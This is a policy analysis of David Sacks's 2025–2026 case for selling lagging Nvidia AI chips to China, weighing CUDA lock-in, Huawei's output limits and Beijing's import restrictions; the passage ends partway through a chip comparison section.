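# David Sacks's case for letting Nvidia sell AI chips to China

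## What Sacks argued in 2025, and about which chips

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that the United States should let Nvidia sell older or deliberately weakened AI chips to China, but not its newest ones. He said these sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology and deny revenue to Huawei, the Chinese company whose chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's.

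Sacks is a venture capitalist who worked at PayPal in its early years. *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) described him as a co-host of All-In, a podcast on technology and politics where he made several of the statements that follow. He held the White House post, which newspapers shortened to "AI czar", from January 2025 until 26 March 2026, and then carried on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks advised and argued in public, but neither job gave him the power to grant an export licence. President Trump and the Commerce Department made those decisions.

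### The chips, the software and the licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once. Developers link thousands of them to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and they need chips again to run the finished model for users. Two properties of these chips matter here: arithmetic speed, measured in operations per second (FLOPS), and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China based on arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, and Nvidia designed the H20 to take advantage of that gap.

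The H20 is based on the H100, which the Biden administration barred from China in 2022. Nvidia then released the H800, a version of the H100 cut back just enough to fall under the limit. After the administration barred that too in 2023, Nvidia reduced the H100's performance further, as Deccan Herald described, and sold the result in China as the H20.

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia built the H20 to be worse, but it never weakened the H200, which was once among the best chips, though newer ones have since surpassed it. A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) placed the H200 second to the Blackwell line and two generations behind the Rubin chips that Nvidia was then preparing. Sacks called both the H20 and the H200 "lagging" and "deprecated", which affects how much his argument permits.

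Huawei's Ascend chips are individually weaker, but Huawei makes up for some of this by linking hundreds of them into a single system, the CloudMatrix 384.

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform, a set of programming tools and ready-made libraries that developers use to run code on Nvidia chips. A team that has tuned its code for CUDA has to redo part of that work before the code runs well on an Ascend chip. *Implications of H20 Sale Resumption to China* (2025), a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, compares this to Intel's hold on the processor market. Sun and DEC made chips that were technically as good, but so many developers and manufacturers had built on Intel's that switching was too expensive. When Sacks spoke of the "American AI stack", he meant the chips and everything built on them, including CUDA, the models and the cloud services.

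Export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, writes the rules and handles licence applications. A chip below the limits set in the rules needs no licence. If BIS requires one, Nvidia has to apply before it ships, and BIS can approve the sale, refuse it, or attach conditions such as limits on who may buy. A licence requirement is therefore effectively a ban if BIS grants no licences, but if it grants many, sales can continue under government supervision. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government effectively banned those sales by requiring one. In July, the government promised to grant licences.

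### April to July 2025: from defending the ban to defending the sales

In April Sacks was on the other side of the H20 question. The White House had just announced that it would restrict the chip, along with a comparable one from Nvidia's competitor AMD, as Fortune (2025) recounted, and Nvidia expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion. On All-In's *Trump vs Harvard, Nvidia export controls, how DEI killed Hollywood*, an episode released on 19 April, the host asked Sacks what lay behind it. About ten minutes into the recording he answered that there was "a view that this chip is just frankly too good". (The wording comes from a machine transcript, which contains errors and numbers the speakers without naming them, but the host calls on Sacks by name just before he speaks.)

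Sacks argued against selling the H20 because of its memory bandwidth. Nvidia had cut the chip's arithmetic speed, measured in FLOPS, but its bandwidth was higher than the H100's, and Sacks said that bandwidth now mattered more than FLOPS. He pointed to two newer techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its attempts scored, and test-time compute, in which it uses more processing on each answer.

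Sacks also asked critics of the ban whether they would sell China the GB200, a Blackwell product, and whether they would sell a million of them, or five million. He argued that anyone who said no had accepted that some technology was too sensitive to sell, and was only disputing where to draw the line. He said that he wanted controls, that many Western companies ignored evasion because it was profitable, and that BIS had too few staff for inspection and enforcement.

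Other people raised the case for selling in that conversation. The host, Jason Calacanis, cited two investors, Gavin Baker and Bill Gurley, who thought that bans would drive China to make its own chips. David Friedberg, another of the hosts, thought China would do so either way. The guest, the comedian Tim Dillon, then said "I think we should keep them dependent" and joked about hiding surveillance tools in the chips. Sacks did not take up the idea, but three months later his own position was close to Dillon's, without the surveillance.

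By May he was making the dependence argument himself, about countries other than China. On 20 May he posted on X about Malaysia, where a deputy minister had announced a national AI system that would run models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips. Fortune (2025) reported that he cited her speech as justification for repealing a Biden administration rule on chip exports worldwide, and Malay Mail (2025) quoted him as saying the repeal had come "just in time". The example was shaky, because Malaysian officials withdrew her statement within a day and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in the country. The All-In (2025) notes for the 24 May episode link to a post by Sacks that is very probably the one about Malaysia, since it is listed beside an article on the Malaysian launch.

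In that episode, All-In's *Bond crisis looming?*, Sacks described a trip to the Gulf states and set out the argument at length. Since October 2023, he said, American companies had needed a specific licence for every AI chip they shipped to the region. He thought this had pushed rich and friendly governments towards a Chinese package of Huawei chips and DeepSeek models. The Trump administration's replacement would let them buy American chips on two conditions. They would put a dollar into American data centres for each dollar they put into data centres at home, and American companies would own and operate at least 80% of the chips in the Gulf. Sacks based his case on a view of technology markets that he attributed to Silicon Valley and thought Washington lawyers had missed. In this view, whoever builds the largest ecosystem of partners and developers wins, because users seldom leave a platform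 once they have settled on it. He wanted other countries "hooked on our platforms" before China could catch up.

Sacks did not extend this argument to China. "I think export controls on China, that makes sense", he said a little over an hour in, but he did not want to give up market share in the rest of the world. When a co-host brought up Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who opposed the controls altogether, Sacks said he would "split the baby". He agreed with Huang about the Middle East. On China, he went along with what he described as the view of most people in Washington, that the United States could not let China use the most powerful American chips, which have military as well as civilian uses.

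Those words are consistent with selling China chips other than the most powerful ones. But Sacks did not suggest lifting the H20 ban, which was then five weeks old and which he had defended.

In June Sacks turned his attention to Huawei. Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg interview, reported that he put Huawei at most two years behind the leading American chip designs and Chinese models only months behind American ones. On television on 20 June he put Nvidia's lead at "one-and-a-half or two years", according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, and said that Americans had to "remain paranoid about China". Such an estimate can support either allowing or banning chip sales. Sacks would soon use it to argue that, with Huawei close behind, a ban on Nvidia hands Huawei customers who would have bought American. Someone more worried about Chinese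 AI than about Huawei's sales could see the same lead as a reason to protect it with a ban.

Between late May and mid-July 2025, Sacks extended his argument from the Gulf to China. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later, according to Rhodium Group, Nvidia announced that it would resume applying for licences to sell the H20. On 15 July Sacks defended the sales in two interviews. On CNBC he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share away from Huawei (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). He told Bloomberg that the sales could deprive Huawei of part of the global market, and said, "We are not selling the latest and greatest chips to China" (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025).

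Programmers call a feature "deprecated" when it still works but its makers no longer recommend it. The word fits the H20 badly, because Nvidia had made the chip for China after the 2023 rules, and Sacks had called its memory its strong point in April. That memory was the same in July.

Deccan Herald reported in July that some members of the administration, including Sacks, had gradually come round to Huang's view, but this does not explain why he changed his mind. The reasons Sacks gave in July were about Huawei. They explain why someone might favour the sales, but not why he changed his position, since Huawei had been just as much a competitor in April. He did not return to the point about memory bandwidth, or say why it was no longer decisive, in the two fullest statements of his later view, his October interview with Bloomberg and his December answer to the radio host Hugh Hewitt. He changed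 his position on only one chip, and he did not propose selling China the newest chips at any point in 2025.

### October and December 2025: the argument in full

The July decision drew objections from members of both parties. According to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025), the White House replied that withholding the H20 could itself help China leapfrog ahead. Sacks spoke about exports more broadly on All-In's *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, listing them as one of the main pillars of Trump's 23 July AI speech, with the American stack as the global standard.

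Sacks discussed China again on 6 October, when Bloomberg Television asked how he saw himself in the debate. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) quoted his reply, "I consider myself to be a China hawk". In a transcript of the interview on Dailymotion, he is more tentative about China than about anywhere else. On the Gulf, he harshly criticised the Biden administration and offered a single test of success, the American share of the world market in five years. He had also put that test to an audience of technology companies in Washington, according to CIO Dive. On China, he said that the question was "very complicated" and that there were arguments on both sides.

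He then gave one argument from each: selling the latest chips would be "too beneficial" for China, while selling nothing would "accelerate their desire to be independent of the American stack". He found "a compelling argument" for a middle option, selling a deprecated chip or simply a less good one. This reasoning is about Chinese motives rather than Huawei's revenue, which had been the main point in July.

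Sacks also argued that critics of Trump's policy were inconsistent. He said the Biden administration had approved the H20 for China in unlimited quantities, while Trump required licences and a 15% surcharge, yet the people who had accepted the first policy attacked the second. He had a point, since the H20 faced tighter terms under Trump than under Biden. But "approved" overstates what the Biden administration did, because, as Semafor noted, Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall outside the Biden-era controls. Sacks himself had described this in April as an example of a company working around the rules.

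On 8 December, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (Fortune, 2025). Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* attributed the decision to continued campaigning by Huang and Sacks. According to Advisor Perspectives, the administration justified it partly on the grounds that the chip was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest, and partly on an assessment that Huawei's linked systems already offered comparable power. Some officials saw the H200 as a compromise because Nvidia had earlier pushed to export a version of Blackwell.

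Four days later Sacks told Bloomberg that the plan had been to sell "not the best but lagging chips" to take market share from Huawei, but he thought Beijing had figured this out and was rejecting the chips. The next day he wrote on X that he had been referring to a Financial Times report.

Sacks made his case most fully on 16 December, in The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025). Hewitt, a conservative broadcaster, had said that the AI race had a gold medal and no silver. A journalist had asked him why, if so, the United States was letting China buy Nvidia's last generation of chips, and Hewitt put the question to Sacks.

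Sacks began with the rule that China may buy lagging chips but not leading-edge ones. He allowed that the H200 might have been leading-edge when it was new, but called it "now a lagging chip". He gave two reasons for selling it. First, China is the world's second-largest chip market, and if Beijing reserves it for Huawei, the company can use the revenue to scale up, reach critical mass and then export cheaply worldwide. Every sale Nvidia makes in China slows this down. Second, he said, China has several hundred thousand AI developers who would rather stay with Nvidia and CUDA. If they were cut off from Nvidia, they would start writing for Huawei's chips, and Huawei would gain the software ecosystem it lacks. He claimed only "some value in maintaining a Chinese dependency", which is much more modest than what he had said about lock-in when discussing the Gulf.

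Sacks described his rule as bipartisan and dated it back to the Biden administration. That is wrong for the H200, because the Biden rules set a fixed performance ceiling that in 2022 shut out the weaker H100. Under Sacks's rule, the permitted level rises with each new generation of chips, because the previous generation then counts as lagging. Rhodium Group calls this "sliding scale" controls. Sacks conceded to Hewitt that where exactly to draw the line between leading and lagging "is always going to be up for debate", and he did not offer a number of months or a level of performance that would settle it.

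### The four premises

Taken together, the statements from July to December rest on four premises. Sacks argued for the first two. The third he left mostly implicit.

1. Sales keep Chinese developers on American software. They prefer CUDA, on this view, and will move to Huawei's platform in large numbers only if they cannot get Nvidia's chips.

2. Sales take revenue from Huawei that it would use to expand and export. This requires trade on a large scale. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, whom Advisor Perspectives cited, put the possible H200 revenue in China at $10 billion a year, provided that Beijing accepted the chips.

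3. Lagging chips help China too little to outweigh these gains. Sacks implied as much by calling the chips deprecated, but to Hewitt he gave no estimate of how much compute (processing capacity for training and running models) the sales would add. The difficulty is that the quantities rise together: the more chips Nvidia sells in China, the more revenue Huawei loses and the more compute Chinese developers gain.

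4. The United States can keep the newest chips out of China. If it cannot, Chinese developers get the leading chips as well as the lagging ones, and the distinction on which Sacks built the policy stops doing any work. In April he had thought that this would take tighter rules, more inspections and a larger BIS.

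## Whether chip sales keep China dependent on American technology

A team that builds AI models on Nvidia chips gradually comes to depend on them. Its engineers write code that calls Nvidia's libraries for common operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. They tune that code for speed on a particular chip and learn Nvidia's debugging tools, and the team hires people who already know CUDA. Each of these makes it harder to move to Huawei's chips.

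How hard it is to leave CUDA also depends on how many other developers use it. More users produce more shared code and advice, which gives new developers more reason to choose it. Economists call this a network effect. It works against Huawei, because a platform with few users has little shared code to attract new ones. CUDA runs on both old and new Nvidia chips, so even a less advanced chip could keep developers using it.

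Sacks spoke of "powerful lock in" on The Hugh Hewitt Show, and had earlier reasoned the same way about the Gulf. He warned that if China built the largest ecosystem, its values would spread along with its technology.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said more bluntly that he wanted to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted" to the American stack. Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy in Trump's first White House, quoted the remark to attack it in *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, 2025). The word "addicted" implies that Chinese developers would be unable to stop using American technology, which is more than Sacks claimed.

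### Market share as the measure of winning

Sacks said in Pittsburgh that if American companies held, say, 80% of the AI market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. If Huawei held 80%, he said, something would have gone "very, very wrong". He told Bloomberg in October that he did not want a repeat of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, in which Huawei became the largest equipment supplier.

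He was less consistent about what the 80% should be a share of. Dille, an editor at the technology news site MeriTalk, reported that Sacks used the share of global compute, but in October Sacks spoke of the whole stack, chips and models together. If an Indonesian company runs a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips, for example, the United States gains by the first measure but has a mixed result by the second. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested counting the tokens (fragments of text) that models process. But Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) pointed out that this would be hard, especially for Chinese systems.

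Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued at the same event that chip sales to China are self-defeating if the aim is market share for the American stack. Even older chips, he said, help Chinese companies improve the models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Huawei, but that does not answer Amodei's point about models.

Some in Congress object to measuring the AI race by market share alone. At Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's testimony before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026).

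### The critics of "addiction"

Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accept that lock-in exists. In *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), they credit Nvidia with nearly two decades of work on CUDA and agree that developers who build on it are more likely to keep buying American products. But they doubt that lock-in would last in China or give Washington much control.

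They compare a chip to a generator. A utility can raise its prices or cut off the supply, but the maker of a generator can't control it after the sale, and the owner can add other power sources or replace it. Similarly, a Chinese company that owns Nvidia chips can run whatever code it likes on them while it prepares to use domestic ones.

A company that depends on Nvidia will want the next generation of chips as its current ones age, so Washington could threaten to withhold them. But that threat also gives the company a reason to stop relying on Nvidia. The full version of the commentary, published by Just Security, argues that earlier export controls had already damaged Chinese companies' trust in American suppliers.

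CNAS's best evidence comes from American companies. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips and then moved most of its computing to chips from Amazon and Google, while Google moved its own training to chips it designed itself. Both companies could buy Nvidia's newest products, but access alone did not keep them dependent on Nvidia. However, these examples make switching to Huawei look easier than it is, because Anthropic moved to well-established alternatives and both companies could pay specialists to do the work. Most of the several hundred thousand developers Sacks was talking about cannot afford that help.

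Pottinger and Tobin argue in The Free Press that an adversary's dependence on American technology is no comfort if it uses that technology against the United States. They compare taking comfort in such dependence to being pleased that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used American-made aircraft. They also say Beijing has sought technological self-reliance since 1949, so chip sales will not persuade it to stop.

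Sacks takes Huawei's rise in telecoms as a lesson in what happens when America gives up a market, but Pottinger and Tobin see it as a warning against relying on the Chinese market. Nortel and Lucent, once leading Western equipment makers, bet heavily on China. Huawei and other Chinese companies absorbed their expertise, displaced them in China and then beat them abroad. Neither comparison is much of a guide to chip sales, because a company learns far less about manufacturing a processor from buying a finished one than from working alongside its maker.

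### Moving a model to Huawei's chips

Most developers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework, usually the open-source PyTorch, and the framework runs each operation using a routine written for the chip in use. Huawei supplies these routines for its Ascend chips. The finished model is a file of numbers that is not specific to any chip, so a model with a standard design can often run on Ascend with few changes.

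Making a model run fast on a different type of chip is harder than making it run at all. Speed depends on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on one type of chip and closely control how data moves through its memory. A kernel tuned for Nvidia's chips must be rewritten to work on Huawei's, and leading developers write many of their own because new model designs need operations that the standard libraries lack. They also have to adapt the code that passes results between chips. Training is harder still, because one run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and small differences in how chips round numbers can spoil it.

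DeepSeek did much of this work for Ascend in 2026. On 30 September it released Ascend support for six software packages, including a language for writing kernels, a library for multiplying matrices and another for communication between chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, described the relationship as a trade, since Huawei needs a leading AI lab to prove its hardware on and DeepSeek needs more compute than it can buy. They expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027.

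On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

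The workload helped make these responses fast. According to *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), 97.2% of the input came from a cache, meaning the system had already processed that text and could reuse the results. Each chip handled about 26,000 tokens of new input a second, or 930,000 including cached text. A service with less repeated input would need many more chips for the same traffic.

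DeepSeek's figures also cover only inference, or running a finished model for users. Brokerage research summarised by the Chinese financial news site 中财网 in *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) describes Ascend chips serving users, which frees Nvidia's chips for training. If that is right, Chinese dependence on Nvidia has narrowed to training. The code DeepSeek released also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it has not abandoned Nvidia's platform. In 2025, CNAS predicted something close to this, with Chinese developers building software that could use both countries' chips.

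DeepSeek's licence lets other companies reuse the code, so smaller Chinese developers can now avoid some of the work of switching that was supposed to keep them on CUDA. Huawei has also begun to benefit from the network effect that Sacks described.

### How Beijing responded

Chinese officials began to discourage use of the H20 soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell it. They summoned Nvidia for questioning about the chip's "safety", which Pottinger and Tobin took as an attempt to make the company reveal its technology. In August 2025 the authorities advised Chinese companies against using the H20. Just Security also cited energy-efficiency rules that counted against some American chips. According to CSIS's *U.S. Takes 10% Stake in Intel and Nvidia Halts H20 Production*, Nvidia then halted production of the H20 for China and planned a Blackwell-based alternative.

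Beijing did not change its mind at first when offered a stronger chip, the H200. "They're rejecting our chips," Sacks told Bloomberg in December, attributing this to a desire for "semiconductor independence". He was relying on a less definite report in the Financial Times, which said that China was preparing to limit access by making buyers justify their purchases to the authorities. Bloomberg noted that Beijing had neither accepted nor refused the H200 publicly, and was considering as much as $70 billion in support for its own chip industry.

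Sacks took the reported refusal as a sign that Beijing understood the contest as he did. The Chinese government "sees the same thing that we do", he told The Hugh Hewitt Show, and he compared its aim to America's wish for energy independence.

For months, almost no H200s reached China. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May 2026 that the chip had yet to earn any revenue there and that she did not know whether Beijing would allow imports. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if they said how many they needed and why. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the total might be under 200,000, and noted that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Chinese companies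 had asked for more than twice as many H200s as officials might allow.

Beijing wanted the change to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it continued to pursue self-sufficiency, according to analysts cited in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 chips in August, according to Moon (2026), *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. They were meant to go to Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

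By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, despite demand from Chinese technology companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). In late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, but in the quarter to 25 October it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China. On 17 November Kress said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so it is unclear how far Beijing was responsible for the decision.

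### What the refusal implies about dependence

Beijing's behaviour gives Sacks some support. Chinese officials would have had less reason to turn away chips that their own companies wanted if they had thought CUDA was easy to stop using. The size of the companies' requests also fits his claim that Chinese developers would rather stay with Nvidia.

But Beijing had reasons to limit imports that were unrelated to CUDA. It wanted to protect domestic chipmakers' sales, and it said American chips might be a cybersecurity risk. Chinese demand for the chips is also ambiguous evidence of dependence on CUDA, because Chinese labs are short of compute and would want any good chip they could get, whatever software came with it.

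Sacks's other inference is weaker. In his Silicon Valley examples, developers choose a platform for themselves and then find it hard to leave. The Chinese government can overrule developers' choices, and in 2026 it did so by letting in some H200s for training, where domestic chips were weakest, and holding back most of the rest. Even when Washington allowed sales, Beijing decided how much Chinese developers could depend on Nvidia.

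Sacks predicted that developers cut off from Nvidia would start writing software for Huawei, and his supporters can reply that DeepSeek did so while it was short of Nvidia chips. Huang similarly told Congress in December 2026 that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). This argument plausibly explains DeepSeek's motives. But American rules caused only part of the shortage, since Washington had licensed H200s that Beijing would not let in. DeepSeek was also adapting its software to Chinese chips by September 2025, before Trump opened sales of the H200. More generous American licences might have slowed that work, but only if Beijing had accepted the chips.

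## Whether older chips slow Huawei more than they help China

Sacks claimed that selling older chips to China reduces Huawei's revenue and helps China little. Both effects depend on whether Huawei could have filled the orders itself. In a hypothetical year, Chinese companies want 1.0 million chips, counted in units of equal performance, but Huawei can make only 0.6 million. If Nvidia sells China 0.3 million, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China's supply rises to 0.9 million. If Huawei could instead make the full 1.0 million and buyers prefer Nvidia, the same sale cuts Huawei's sales to 0.7 million and leaves China's supply unchanged.

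The dispute depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or production capacity. If it is short of capacity, Sacks's argument fails even if Nvidia sells more chips. If Huawei supplies 0.6 million units, Nvidia would have to sell 0.4 million before Huawei lost any orders, and by then Chinese companies would have all the compute they wanted.

Sacks's stated aim in July 2025, taking market share from Huawei, can succeed without reducing the number of chips Huawei sells. If Nvidia sells 0.3 million units in China, where domestic supply is 0.6 million, Huawei's share falls from 100% to two-thirds, but it sells as many chips as before. This example leaves out prices. A shortage lets Huawei charge more, so competition from Nvidia could reduce Huawei's profit on each chip even if it still sells every chip it makes.

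### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. That July, Rhodium Group, a research firm, reported that US government sources put Huawei's capacity for the year at 200,000 Ascend chips, while others projected 700,000 or more. The higher projections included logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic, which Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through other Chinese companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) also included those dies and estimated 805,000 chips. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg's sources gave a figure only for the 910C, then Huawei's best chip. They expected about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number.

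The latest figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, which estimates Huawei's output at 800,000 chips in 2025 and about 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million chips match the performance of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip on which the H20 and H200 are based. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Nvidia's lead in total performance at roughly 25 to one.

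Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 because it would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. It is hard to make, and CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, had only begun to produce it in quantity. Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei chips, assuming no smuggling.

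They were nearly right about that part, which Epoch AI puts at 240,000. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will consist of 750,000 with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 made mostly from the last of its foreign stock, and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. Half of the total will therefore use memory that Huawei probably would not have chosen if it had enough HBM.

Even 1.5 million may be too high. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the 950PR, the model with slower memory, had reached the market only in small numbers. He expected systems built on the stronger 950DT to ship in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

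Chip manufacturing limits Huawei as well. US-led controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, from SMIC, the company that makes most of Huawei's logic dies. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect, and Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made the dies in the 950 series about 40% smaller than those in the 910C. In 2025 Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would soon have spare capacity and only memory would hold Huawei back. By November 2026 SMIC was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

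Huawei had plenty of customers. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out there by August. Xu said that Ascend fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company also put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home.

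All this matches the version of the example in which Huawei can make only 0.6 million units. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing left waiting in Hong Kong had about two-thirds of the raw processing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. If Beijing had let them in, China would have gained that compute, and Huawei would probably still have sold every chip it could make.

### The gap between Chinese and American data centres

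Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of how much compute China can assemble from its own chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They used records of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

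They estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, is about 14 times Horinger's size. It has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, more than all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

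This comparison supports Sacks's critics more than Sacks, because if China has so little compute, each imported chip makes a larger difference. The comparison also weakens the claim that Huawei was about to take over the world market, at least for now.

### Sacks's longer-run argument

Sacks could reply that the example covers a single year, while he worried that a home market reserved for Huawei would fund its later expansion and exports. If Huawei is short of capacity today, it would spend new revenue on adding more.

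Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. It has also invested in factories. Patel and colleagues estimated that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier. According to 虎嗅网, Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers there, though Nvidia had an interest in saying so.

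But money alone does not easily fix Huawei's main shortages, because US controls restrict both foreign HBM and the best lithography machines, and new memory factories take years to reach full output. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. Nvidia's chip sales could hardly take that much business from Huawei, and they would give China compute, which withholding memory does not. Rhodium Group expected the administration to keep the controls on chipmaking equipment even as it relaxed those on chips. Those equipment controls cause much of the slowdown at Huawei that Sacks wanted chip sales to cause.

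Huawei also looks unlikely to export cheap chips soon. In September 2026 it raised its quoted price for the 950DT to more than $37,000, up 20% to 50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cited Reuters. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would match the memory bandwidth per dollar of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip costing about $40,000. At $37,000 it offers a little over half as much.

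The argument is stronger for the years around 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculated that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but between half and nearly four-fifths of Nvidia's output in 2026. Production on that scale could leave Huawei with chips to export. It is hard to say how much of the growth would depend on Nvidia's absence from China, because the Chinese government wants the industry for its own reasons and can subsidise it, and Huawei has income from phones and network equipment.

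### What counts as "lagging"

Sacks used the word for both the H20 and the H200, but the H200 is far faster. The table below measures speed in H100-equivalents, which *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk defines as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is about 2,000 trillion. The figures for the H20 and H200 and the B300's memory size are based on Nvidia's specifications, and the rest are from Epoch AI.

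| Chip | Processing speed (H100 = 1) | Memory size | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 2.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | up to 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

Which of Huawei's Ascend chips is best depends on the work. The 950DT has faster memory than the older 910C and can double its speed by using 4-bit numbers, but it is slower than the 910C on 8-bit numbers.

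The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H200 performs 1,979 trillion, so it takes about 6.7 H20s to equal one H200 in raw processing. But the H200 has only 20% more memory bandwidth.

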